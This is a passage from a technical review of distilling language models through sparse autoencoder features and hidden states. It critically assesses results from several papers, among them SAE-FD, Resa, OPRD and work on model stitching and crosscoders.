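limits it to between 0.2 and 10, and moves the actual weight 5% of the way towards it. With $\rho = 0.15$, a task loss of 2 and a distillation loss of 0.1, the target weight is 3.5. In one short task the weight fell from 10 to 0.2 as the model learned. With a fixed weight of 1, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost an average of 2.38 points on earlier tasks, and with the adaptive weight it lost 0.46.

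The main benchmark has eight tasks, including sentiment in central-bank minutes, Python completion and simplified German news. The table compares the method with plain squared error on the raw activations. Average accuracy is the mean score on all eight tasks at the end of training. Forgetting is the mean change in score, in percentage points, on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

| Model | Target | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
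|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Raw activations | 51.31 | −0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | SAE-FD | 53.50 | −0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Raw activations | 56.80 | −3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | SAE-FD | 57.13 | −1.47 |

SAE-FD did better in every comparison, but most of the benefit came from matching hidden states at all. Vicuna without protection against forgetting scored 40.2 and lost 15.4 points on earlier tasks. Matching raw activations raised its score by about 11 points, and SAE-FD added another 2.

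The 0.33-point lead on Mistral is too small to rely on. The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds on this benchmark and uses a single task order. It also gives two scores for SAE-FD on Mistral, 57.80 in the main results and 57.13 in this comparison, which differ by twice that lead. On Llama-2, doubling the stored examples from 50 to 100 should have helped but lowered accuracy from 52.43 to 51.65, which also suggests that differences of less than a point may be noise. Zhang and colleagues did average over three task orders on a simpler four-task benchmark, but they report no raw-activation baseline there. The 2-point lead on Vicuna and the lower forgetting on Mistral are harder to dismiss as noise.

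Even if SAE-FD reliably beat the baseline, that wouldn't show that the SAE was the cause, because the two also use different losses. The baseline uses plain squared error on the whole vector, while SAE-FD uses a cosine term, a magnitude term and a mask that excludes inactive features. Adding a cosine term on raw activations to the baseline might narrow the gap.

The cosine term also doesn't use the sparse code. It compares pre-activations, the values before the ReLU, and nearly all 32,768 of these can be non-zero. If 64 active features had strength 1 and the others were around −0.05, the inactive ones would make up 56% of the vector's squared length. In an SAE with an ordinary linear encoder, matching pre-activations would be equivalent to matching the raw activations with some directions weighted more than others. The gated encoder is not linear, but someone with only the published codes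 would still lack the inactive values and couldn't calculate this term.

The magnitude term needs only the teacher's active features and their strengths, so it would work with published codes if the recipient also had the encoder. On Llama-2, average accuracy was 52.57 with the magnitude term alone, 51.29 with the cosine term alone, and 52.70 with both. Using only the magnitude term raised forgetting from 0.46 to 0.84 points. The accuracy result is moderately encouraging because the term a recipient could use did nearly as well as the full loss.

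Zhang and colleagues stored raw activations rather than codes, using about 0.8 GB per task, which is enough for roughly 98,000 tokens. Codes for the same tokens would take only 15 MB at the 155 bytes per token calculated earlier. Storing codes would have brought the experiment closer to what a provider might publish.

The frozen SAE also became less accurate as the model changed. On the benchmark's text, the share of variance it explained in Vicuna's activations fell by 4.4 percentage points over the eight tasks, to 90.29%. The drop is small, but the student was only a lightly adjusted version of the same model. A student with different weights, width or training history would start much further from the activations the SAE was made for.

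## Fitting the target to a student of another size or family

A student that didn't start as a copy of the teacher needs a map between its hidden states and the teacher's. The map can be simpler when the two models organise what they have learned in more similar ways.

### Mapping one model's state onto another's

Model stitching measures this similarity. It runs the lower layers of one trained model, translates the resulting hidden state, and lets the upper layers of another model finish the prediction. Chen and colleagues, in the paper on model stitching cited in the first section, joined pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. (A different Chen led the work on adapting Gemma 2 to its SAEs.) Their maps are affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. For a smaller model $A$ and a larger model $B$,

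$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow .$$

Both language models stay frozen. Training minimises the squared error of each map, plus the error of going from one model to the other and back:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow(h_A), h_A\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow(h_B), h_B\big).$$

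The table gives the next-token loss in nats. In "Large into small", the computation starts in the large model and finishes in the small one, the same direction as most distillation. The last column gives the loss when the large model's state is converted to the small model's width and back.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Large into small | Small into large | Large, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
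| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

Running the early layers in the large model and mapping its state into the small model's upper layers raised the small model's loss by 8% to 17%. That increase is modest for two networks that never trained together, so a linear map seems to translate most of what they share. But none of the small models predicted better with the large model's state than with its own. This is partly because the map was trained to reproduce the small model's state, which gave it no incentive to pass on information that the small model lacks. The frozen upper layers had also never learned to use such information. As with the loss increases from splicing, these increases don't limit a student that is still learning.

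Chen and colleagues also moved single directions from Gemma 2 9B to 2B. For each of 20 European languages, they took the average difference between the 9B model's activations on that language and on English, and mapped it to the 2B model. They then shifted the 2B model's activations along this direction and counted how often it answered English prompts in that language. It answered in German on 79% of prompts with the mapped direction and 81% with a direction computed in the 2B model. The figures were 48% and 85% for Greek, 6% and 72% for Hungarian, and 0% and 50% for Latvian.

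The 2B model represents Hungarian, since its own Hungarian direction works. The map missed that direction, probably because Chen and colleagues fitted the map to mostly English web text. Transfer tended to work better for languages more common in that text. Someone training a student for law or chemistry should therefore include text from those subjects when fitting the projection.

Features that respond to sentence structure transferred between models more reliably than features that respond to meaning. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. They counted a feature as structural if it stayed active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. When they moved features from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, structural features mostly kept their effect on predictions, while semantic ones tended to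 transfer either well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, a large teacher's most specialised features are the least likely to have a counterpart in a small student.

### Moving a dictionary

The same maps can carry a whole SAE from the small model to the large one. The large model's activation goes down to the small model's space, through the small model's SAE, and back up. Everything except the nonlinearity is affine, so the result is an ordinary SAE for the large model, with weights

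$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}},$$

and correspondingly adjusted biases.

Without further training, the moved SAEs were much worse than the originals. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% in the 9B model. For GPT-2 the figure rose from 11% to 39%, and for Pythia from 17% to 52%. Splicing the reconstruction into Gemma raised the loss by 0.50 nats in the 2B model and 0.85 in the 9B model.

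Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference in width between the models partly explains this loss. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584. The new encoder first compresses an activation to 2,304 dimensions, so it gives the same code to any two activations that differ only in the 1,280 dimensions lost in compression. The new decoder can also write to only 2,304 dimensions. The maps themselves are imperfect too, which adds to the loss.

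The moved SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia, training from it reached high explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from random weights.

Distillation would usually go from a wide teacher's dictionary to a narrower student. A linear head on a student with 2,048 dimensions can produce pre-activations that vary in at most 2,048 independent ways, while a teacher with 4,096 dimensions can produce pre-activations that vary in 4,096. The student therefore can't match all of the teacher's pre-activations, but it might still match the sparse code that remains after the nonlinearity.

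### Students from another family

Chen and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. Models from different families usually split text differently, so their hidden states don't line up token by token. If the teacher's tokenizer keeps "unhelpful" as one token and the student's splits it into "un" and "helpful", a trainer could attach the teacher's code to the student's second token, where both models have processed the same text. Feature labels have one advantage over logits here, because they aren't defined over a vocabulary.

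Direct evidence on hidden states across families is discouraging. In *SilverSpoon-KD*, Davey and Broman (2026) tested their distillation software with GPT-2 Small as the teacher and two 96-million-parameter students. One student was a GPT-2 with narrower feed-forward layers, and the other followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, which differs in its attention, activation function and way of encoding word order. Both had the teacher's width of 768, so training compared the hidden states coordinate by coordinate, with no learned projection.

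The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy; lower is better) and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The teacher had a perplexity of 37.37 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 32.56%.

| Training | GPT-2 student, perplexity | LAMBADA | DeepSeek-style student, perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 107.15 | 15.25% | 117.78 | 16.34% |
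| Hidden states | 97.69 | 17.74% | 246.44 | 0.87% |
| Output probabilities | 133.99 | 6.48% | 127.14 | 6.02% |
| Hidden states, then ordinary text | – | – | 118.49 | 15.06% |
| Output probabilities, then ordinary text | – | – | 117.28 | 14.96% |

Matching hidden states helped the GPT-2 student and badly hurt the DeepSeek-style one, even though Davey and Broman had added a heavily weighted loss on the teacher's outputs. After another 60,000 steps of ordinary training, the DeepSeek-style student had recovered only to about the level of a student that had trained for 60,000 steps in total without a teacher.

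Davey and Broman conclude that the loss forced the student's states into a form that its layers can't naturally produce. For example, GPT-2 adds a vector for each word's position to its residual stream, while the DeepSeek design handles position inside attention, so the student presumably used capacity to imitate something it didn't need. But the students also differed in depth, since the DeepSeek-style one had 6 layers and the GPT-2 one had 12. Each result also comes from a single run with a small, weak teacher.

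A sparse target might avoid some of this trouble, because a student with a learned head doesn't have to adopt the teacher's coordinates or reproduce the whole vector. In the image experiments described earlier, sparse labels worked better than FitNets when the student's design differed from the teacher's. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison across language model families.

Features from one model family can also help a model from another through the training data. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE features to identify what a training set lacks and has a language model write new examples to fill the gaps. Examples based on features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and Qwen gained more from Llama's features than from its own. The paper presents this as a sign that the models share a feature space. That conclusion seems too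 strong, because the models were trained on ordinary text, which any of them could learn from regardless of how it represents features. The method would still work for a student of any width or family.

Researchers are also trying to build dictionaries that each serve several models, which is the subject of *SharedSAE* (2026). If the teacher is closed, only its provider could build one.

### Base models and their descendants

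An SAE trained on one model often still works on a modified copy of that model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, then used it to read the activations of post-trained versions in conversation. The SAE has 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at each token. A provider could also use one SAE for several versions of a model, so that whoever trains a student wouldn't have to learn new labels for each version.

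A base model's SAE doesn't always work on a finetuned version of that model. The project report *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that the SAE for Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version finetuned on mathematics, where the two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For Gemma-2b and a version finetuned on Python code, the similarity was only 0.67, and the SAE performed much worse on the finetuned model. The Python version had also gone through instruction training first, so both kinds of training had moved it away from the base model.

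Removing weights can be less disruptive than finetuning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half of the weights set to zero. The variance left unexplained by the SAEs rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when the pruning method took account of the activations that each weight multiplies, and to 7.7% when it removed the smallest weights. Removing the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

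These results favour a student that starts as a copy of the teacher or of the teacher's base model. The teacher's owner can make such a student, but an outsider who sees only a closed model's features can't.

### How many features a narrow student can hold

A linear map can't preserve all 4,096 dimensions in 2,048, but a narrow student may still be able to hold the sparse code because the code is nonlinear. Suppose the teacher has three perpendicular features and never activates more than one at a time. A student with two dimensions can represent them as three directions 120° apart. When the first is active, the dot products of the student's state with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into the teacher's exact code, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active together, the student's head gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features active but at half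 strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the student's state is zero.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, by Sarkar and Deka, turns this idea into an estimate of how wide a student must be. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tokens on which an average feature is inactive. Borrowing from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, they estimate that each dimension can hold

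$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features. A student of width $d_S$ then holds $d_S\, g(\alpha)$ features, and a teacher with $F$ features needs a student of at least the critical width $d^* = F / g(\alpha)$. A narrower student keeps the most important features and drops the rest, and their combined importance sets a minimum loss that no amount of training can remove.

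The proof assumes that all the information the student represents must pass through one narrow layer. That suits a toy network better than a transformer, which can spread information over many tokens and retrieve it through attention. The formula also fails for dense features. At $\alpha = 0$, where every feature is always active, it gives infinite capacity, and the paper uses 1 instead.

To apply the formula, Sarkar and Deka trained SAEs on Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 dimensions wide. At layer 12 they counted 28,665 live features, with an average of 218 active at each token. These counts give $\alpha \approx 0.992$, about 27 features per dimension and a critical width of 1,065. They then trained students of five widths, all with the teacher's 24 layers, to match the teacher's output probabilities.

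| Student width | Parameters | Features the formula drops | Final loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The losses fall in the predicted order, but the widest student is a problem for the theory. It has the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero, and its loss of 0.586 nats must come from training. Sarkar and Deka call this loss an architectural baseline and assume that it is the same at every width. More likely, the students hadn't finished learning. They were trained on about 0.49 billion tokens, while the Pythia teacher was trained on about 300 billion. Extending the training by a third lowered the narrowest student's loss by another 2.8%,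 so even that loss had not reached its minimum.

After subtracting the baseline, Sarkar and Deka fitted a factor of 8.97 to the remaining four students to convert the theory's units to nats. The curve explains 99.3% of the variation in the losses, but a simple power law in the width, which needs no SAE, explains 99.8%. Wider students also have many more parameters, so almost any account of distillation would predict the same ordering of losses. On toy networks with known features, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured losses. The paper describes 93.9% as both the accuracy and the average percentage error, so it is unclear how close the predictions were.

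The critical width also depends heavily on the SAE. Writing $L_0$ for the average number of active features, $1-\alpha$ is $L_0/F$, and the formula becomes

$$d^* = L_0 \ln \frac{F}{L_0}.$$

With 218 active features out of 28,665 live ones, the critical width is 1,065. If Sarkar and Deka had trained an SAE with 64 active features and the same number of live ones, the critical width for the same teacher would have been 391. Their dictionary had 32,768 entries, so it couldn't have found more features than that, however many Pythia has. For layer 8, the paper gives an $L_0$ of about 7,400 in its description of SAE training, which would imply a critical width of about 10,600, but 235 in its final measurements, which implies 1,147.

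The formula may be more useful for a feature target than for the teacher as a whole, because the code the student has to represent is known. For 64 active features out of 65,536, the critical width is 444. Even if the true requirement were several times larger, a student with 2,048 dimensions could probably represent the code, though it would also need room for everything the code leaves out. Computing the features from text would be harder than representing them.

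Sarkar and Deka also found that narrow students keep broad concepts. They trained probes for six properties, such as whether a text is French or about medicine. At a width of 128, where the formula drops 88% of the features, probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.27 percentage points. Tests on broad topics may therefore miss most of what a narrow student has lost.

### Resa

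*Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to using an SAE to transfer a skill from one language model to another. The target was R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The main source was Tina-STILL, a version of R1-Distill that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for solving problems correctly.

Wang and colleagues first trained an SAE with 65,536 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the source's activations after a feed-forward sublayer in the middle of the network. The training text contained questions and final answers but no reasoning steps. They then froze the SAE and inserted it at the same place in the target. As in the work on adapting Gemma 2 to its SAEs, they trained low-rank adapters throughout the target to bring its predictions with the SAE closer to its predictions without it. After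 training, they removed the SAE and kept the adapters. The SAE fits into the target only if the source and target have the same width, and Wang and colleagues used models with the same architecture.

Unlike training a student on the teacher's codes, this method transfers information from source to target only through the SAE's weights. The target never receives the source's activations, and the loss doesn't compare the two models' features.

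R1-Distill, the target, averaged 41.18% on six mathematics and science benchmarks before tuning and 47.28% after tuning with the SAE. Tina-STILL, the source, averaged 48.16%. Ordinary finetuning of the target on the same questions and answers gave only 39.00%. On these figures alone, tuning with the SAE seems to have transferred most of what the source had gained from RL.

Wang and colleagues then varied the source model, using R1-Distill before any RL and versions of it trained with up to 3,000 RL steps. They either finetuned an existing SAE on the source model's activations or trained a new one from scratch.

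| RL steps behind the source | Finetuned SAE | SAE from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (R1-Distill itself) | 44.73 | 48.06 |
| 1 | 47.98 | 47.69 |
| 10 | 44.43 | 45.26 |
| 50 | 46.93 | 49.31 |
| 100 | 49.46 | 48.88 |
| 500 | 48.43 | 45.77 |
| 2,000 (Tina-STILL) | 47.28 | 47.36 |
| 3,000 | 45.11 | 47.20 |

When R1-Distill was its own source, with an SAE trained from scratch, it improved to 48.06%, slightly more than with the RL-trained source. This gain isn't evidence that the SAE carried over a stronger teacher's ability, since the run had no stronger teacher. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already latent in R1-Distill and that the procedure brings it out. However, the RL-trained source led by 2.55 points with finetuned SAEs, and by 1.34 points on a second dataset with SAEs trained from scratch.

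Differences of this size may well be noise. One RL step can hardly change a model's abilities, yet it changed the finetuned column by 3.25 points. Two of the six benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 30 questions each. One more correct answer on either raises the average over all six by 0.56 points, so the gap between Tina-STILL and the tuned target amounts to fewer than two correct answers. At an accuracy of one third, the standard error on 30 questions is about 8.6 percentage points.

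The choice of checkpoint also raised the scores. The reported 47.28% is the best result from four checkpoints of the target model on the same benchmarks, and the four averaged 46.20%. On the second dataset, the reported 48.95% is the best of ten, which averaged 44.63%. The starting score for R1-Distill may also be too low. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) reports R1-Distill scores 6 to 9 points above those in the Resa paper on three of the six benchmarks, based on 256 attempts at every question. Substituting these scores would raise R1-Distill's six-benchmark average from 41.18% to about 44.9%, though the two papers may have used different sampling settings. Resa probably still improves on R1-Distill, but likely by much less than 6 points.

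The features that Wang and colleagues identified with reasoning don't explain the gain either. They counted a feature as a reasoning feature if, in a standard prompt, it was active only at the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. They then repeated the procedure at 26 layers. Layer 18 gave the best result, 49.42%, and had no reasoning features. Layer 19 had the most, five, and scored 47.66%. The four layers with no reasoning features averaged 47.4%, and the eleven with three or more averaged 47.0%.

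Wang and colleagues point instead to the overall pattern across layers, where three clusters fitted to the feature counts fall in similar places to three fitted to the scores. But every layer scored between 45.48% and 49.42%, and three clusters fitted to nearly equal scores would be about evenly spaced anyway.

In another test, they trained the adapters on two related Qwen models and attached them to R1-Distill without further training. The scores were 47.54% and 47.86%, about the same as with adapters trained on R1-Distill itself. They see this as evidence that reasoning ability is a module that can be moved between models. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that many small adjustments of this kind improve R1-Distill's answers, whatever the SAE contains. Repeating the test with an SAE trained on random vectors, or on text unrelated to mathematics, would help to distinguish between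 these explanations.

### New features or better use of shared ones

Yu and colleagues examined which features inside students had changed after on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The student learns from the difference between the teacher's probabilities and its own, with no feature target.

They compared models with crosscoders, which can share one code between models as well as between layers. For hidden states $h_m$ of several models at the same token,

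$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m h_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_m = D_m z .$$

Each feature has one strength at a token but a separate decoder direction in every model. If its direction is long in the teacher and very short in the student, it contributes to the teacher's state but very little to the student's. Yu and colleagues measured each model's share of the total length of a feature's directions, corrected for differences in width. They assigned a feature to a model if that model's share was above one half.

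They trained one crosscoder for each of three teachers, using the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. The student was again R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters. One teacher, JustRL, is an RL-trained version of the student, and the other two have 7 billion parameters. Before distillation, the student averaged 41.6% accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher | Teacher's own features | Accuracy after distillation | Teacher's accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
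|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | 0 | 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% |
| Skywork 7B | 42 | 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 30 | 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% |

None of the teachers' own features passed to the student. For the larger teachers' 42 and 30 features, the student's average share was 0.19 before and after distillation, and its share for any one feature changed by no more than 0.015. The student didn't develop features of its own either.

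What changed was how the student used features it already shared with the teacher. A crosscoder doesn't normally show this, because its single code mixes all the models. Yu and colleagues solved the problem by putting the same student's activation into both student inputs and leaving the teacher's input as it was. If $W_B$ and $W_O$ are the encoder weights for the student before and after distillation, and $h$ and $h'$ are its hidden states before and after at the same token, the encoder's output before the nonlinearity changes by

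$$(W_B + W_O)\,(h' - h).$$

The teacher's part cancels, so any feature that switches on or off does so because the student's state has moved.

Distillation changed firing rates only slightly. For each teacher, over 98% of the student's frequently used features stayed within 20% of their original rate. With JustRL as the teacher, many of the largest changes were in features for words that steer a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often after distillation, compared with 52% more in the teacher.

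Such adjustments can affect a student's accuracy. In a further experiment with Qwen models, Yu and colleagues first trained some students on a few hundred of the teacher's answers, which made later distillation more effective. They then added the resulting change in feature strengths to the activations of a student that had skipped this first stage, without changing its weights. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had gone through both stages. When they assigned the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy was 15.9%.

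The absence of new features is weaker evidence than it first appears. Distillation from R1-Distill 7B hardly changed the student, so it had little chance to add any. Training lasted 279 steps at a low learning rate. The crosscoders covered one middle layer and had 32,768 features. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of that size has an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 33,000 tokens, so the student could have learned rarer features that the crosscoders missed. Yu and colleagues also cite Shi and co-authors, who found that finetuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model did create new features.

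Shared features should be the easier part of the target for a student trained on published codes, because the student can already represent them and the codes would show at each token whether the teacher uses them. However, the student in JustRL closed 80% of the gap from output scores alone, so codes would be worth adding only if they helped the student learn when to use these features faster or with less compute.

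Features that only the teacher has are the stronger reason to train on codes. The student closed much less of the gap with the two teachers that had such features, although those teachers were also larger and differed in other ways. Each missing feature has its own entry in the code, so the loss would push the student towards learning it even where it barely affects the next word. But the student might match the code without learning the feature if a learned head computed the feature's activation instead.

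## Combining feature targets with the teacher's outputs

A student whose hidden state carries the teacher's features may still predict differently from the teacher, because a loss on those features doesn't train the later layers that turn the hidden state into a prediction. The indistinguishable students described earlier differed because the code omitted information, but this problem can arise even when the target is the teacher's complete hidden state.

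### One function, many hidden states

Suppose a teacher's final state has two numbers, which its output layer uses as the scores for "yes" and "no", in that order. These are the only possible next words. The state is (3, 0) before "yes" and (0, 3) before "no". A separately trained student stores the two numbers in the opposite order, and its output layer reads them in that order. Both models give the right word a probability of 95%. If feature training then makes the student's state match the teacher's exactly without changing the student's output layer, the student gives the right word a probability of 5%.

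Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, builds a general theory on this ambiguity. Let $h$ be a hidden state, written as a row, and $W$ the weights that read it. For any rotation or reflection $Q$ and any positive number $c$,

$$(c\,hQ)\,(c^{-1}Q^{\top}W) = hW.$$

All the states $c\,hQ$ form one equivalence class. Any of them gives the same predictions if the weights that read it change to match, as with the rotated residual stream in the first section, so a model's predictions depend jointly on the state and those weights. In most transformers this equivalence is exact only for some choices of $Q$, because the normalisation before each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor.

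A feature loss that uses squared error between raw coordinates can penalise harmless changes. When Han rotated the states at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, their squared distance from the originals reached about 700,000 per input, although a network with weights adjusted for the rotation would behave the same.

Other losses ignore rotations, including the ones that ruin the student's predictions. One of these uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two sets of hidden states. For each model, it takes the inner products between the centred states of every pair of inputs and puts them in a matrix $K$. Then

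$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_S, K_T\rangle}{\|K_S\|\,\|K_T\|},$$

which is 1 when the two geometries match. In the yes-or-no example, CKA is 1 both when the student is right 95% of the time and after training has ruined it.

Han argues that a loss with a learned projection between student and teacher still depends on arbitrary coordinates. That isn't true if the projection always fits as well as possible, because it would then undo any rotation. But such a loss is also the same whether or not the student's later layers can still read the state.

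A student can also imitate its teacher's outputs without becoming much like it internally. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured which combinations of words in a prompt most affect a model's answer. Before distillation, three students shared 20% to 22% of the combinations in the teacher's strongest tenth. After distillation, they shared 21% to 32% across six output-based methods.

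### Training on hidden states alone

Han tested the theory by distilling Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers, 1,536 dimensions) into Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers, 896 dimensions). Both were ordinary pretrained models with the same vocabulary. The feature loss was the hint loss from FitNets, applied at several pairs of layers with a learned projection for each pair. Han trained the student for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia articles, using three random seeds per method and no loss on the actual next word.

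| Training target | Perplexity on held-out articles |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 21.15 |
| Hidden states only | 1.6 million to 330 million |
| Logits only | 20.77 |
| Hidden states and logits | 20.94 |

Training on hidden states alone left the student with a perplexity above 151,936, the value for a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The student was therefore assigning high probabilities to wrong tokens. Adding hidden states to the logits as a target made the student slightly worse with every seed. But training on logits alone improved the student by less than 2%, so this experiment left little room for a benefit from features to appear.

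Han reports agreement with the teacher for a much smaller pair of transformers, with 64 and 32 dimensions, on an artificial language. The method recomputed the best-fitting projection at every step, so a badly trained projection can't explain the result. After training on hidden states, the student's most likely next token matched the teacher's at 3% of positions, and its perplexity was about 900,000. Training on logits gave 21% agreement and a perplexity of 1,281, while training on both gave 23% and 1,428. The differences between logits alone and both targets are within the noise.

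In a separate test, Han replaced the middle layers of a student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random weights and repaired it using the 1.5B teacher. Training on logits brought the two models' agreement on the most likely token to about 98%. Fitting a map between their hidden states before training on logits gave the same agreement but took twice the compute. Training also became unstable when the feature loss had a substantial weight. Even at 98% agreement, the repaired student's longer texts drifted away from the teacher's and often became repetitive.

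A teacher's hidden states can contain the information a student needs even when training the student to match them fails. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) tested two ways of using stored hidden states from Qwen3-1.7B. A student trained to match them directly had a perplexity of 83,248, even though its training loss fell. Training on exact logits, recomputed from the same states with the teacher's output matrix, gave a perplexity of about 18.

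Han replaced every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then compared ways of retraining it. Training on CKA alone restored the geometry almost perfectly, with a CKA of 0.999, but perplexity was about three million times the teacher's. Training on logits alone brought perplexity within 2% of the teacher's and CKA to 0.89. The difference is hard to interpret because the CKA loss covered only the last token of each text, while the logit loss covered every token. A logit loss on the last token alone also failed, with perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's.

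These students might also have been easy to fix. In the image experiments described earlier, Tran and colleagues froze a student trained on hidden states and fitted a new classifier on top. The combined model did better than a student trained without a teacher. The equivalent test for a collapsed language model would be to retrain only its output layer. Han's work on a damaged Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this layer matters. After logit training, perplexity was 2.3 times the teacher's when the output layer was frozen and 1.2 times when it was trainable.

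### Teachers and students with a common origin

Training on hidden states alone worked well when the teacher was a modified copy of the student. *OPRD* (On-Policy Representation Distillation; Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used R1-Distill as the student and JustRL, its RL-trained version, as the teacher. The student generates an answer to a mathematics problem, and both models then process that answer. The loss is the squared difference between their hidden states in all 28 layers, over the last 2,000 tokens.

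The table compares this with on-policy distillation from the teacher's outputs, using either the token the student wrote or the student's 16 most likely tokens. Scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts. The AMC is an American math competition that is easier than the AIME.

| Training target | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 32.9 | 21.9 | 62.2 |
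| Output score of the written token | 42.3 | 33.5 | 77.0 |
| Output scores of 16 tokens | 47.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| Hidden states only | 49.8 | 34.6 | 79.1 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 50.8 | 35.6 | 79.5 |

Hidden-state training took 563 minutes instead of about 813 because it never computes scores for the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues also combined it with the loss on the written token. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 42.3% without the feature loss, 47.7% with a feature-loss weight of 1, and 50.2% with a weight of 10.

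The lead over the better output baseline is between 0.6 and 2.7 points. With 30 problems and 16 attempts each, sampling error on one AIME score can reach 2.3 points, so the lead is less certain than the near-complete recovery of the teacher's accuracy. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare with a loss on the full vocabulary.

This pair avoids the mismatch that ruined Han's student. The two models have the same output layer, and their final hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 before training, so the student's later layers could already process activations in the teacher's coordinates. Yu and colleagues' crosscoder study found no features exclusive to the teacher in this pair, which suggests that the student mostly had to learn when to use features it already had.

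For models without a common origin, Yang and colleagues built OPRD-Bridge. For each teacher layer, it keeps only the few directions along which the hidden states vary most. Before the student trains, it fits a linear map that predicts the teacher's coordinates along those directions from the student's hidden state. The directions and the linear map both stay frozen during training. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the mapped states had a cosine similarity of 95% with eight directions but only 77% with 2,048, so the models seem to share little beyond a few dominant directions.

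The bridge raised accuracy, but less than output training did. Average accuracy on the same three competitions was 2.8% for the original student, 11.2% with the bridge and 15.3% with the output loss on the written token. Training with the bridge first and the output loss afterwards gave 13.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the output layer, which gets no gradient from the bridge. Students trained with the bridge did write answers that were a third as long and much less repetitive.

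The paper also emphasises that the bridge matches output training when only the best of 16 attempts counts, but those figures look unreliable. The two students have identical scores on all three competitions, and the original student's best-of-16 score on the AMC problems (3.5%) is lower than its average (7.5%), which is impossible.

*LastOPD* (2026) found that the benefit of such a bridge can be brief. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, OPRD-Bridge alone ended at 12.12%. Adding the output loss raised this to 53.70%, but the output loss alone reached 53.40%. One variant of the bridge rose to nearly 50% by step 10 and collapsed by step 20. The paper suggests that a teacher's hidden state mixes a part the student can use with a part it can't. The student would match the usable part within a few steps, and further training would then pull it towards the rest.

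### Targets the student can use

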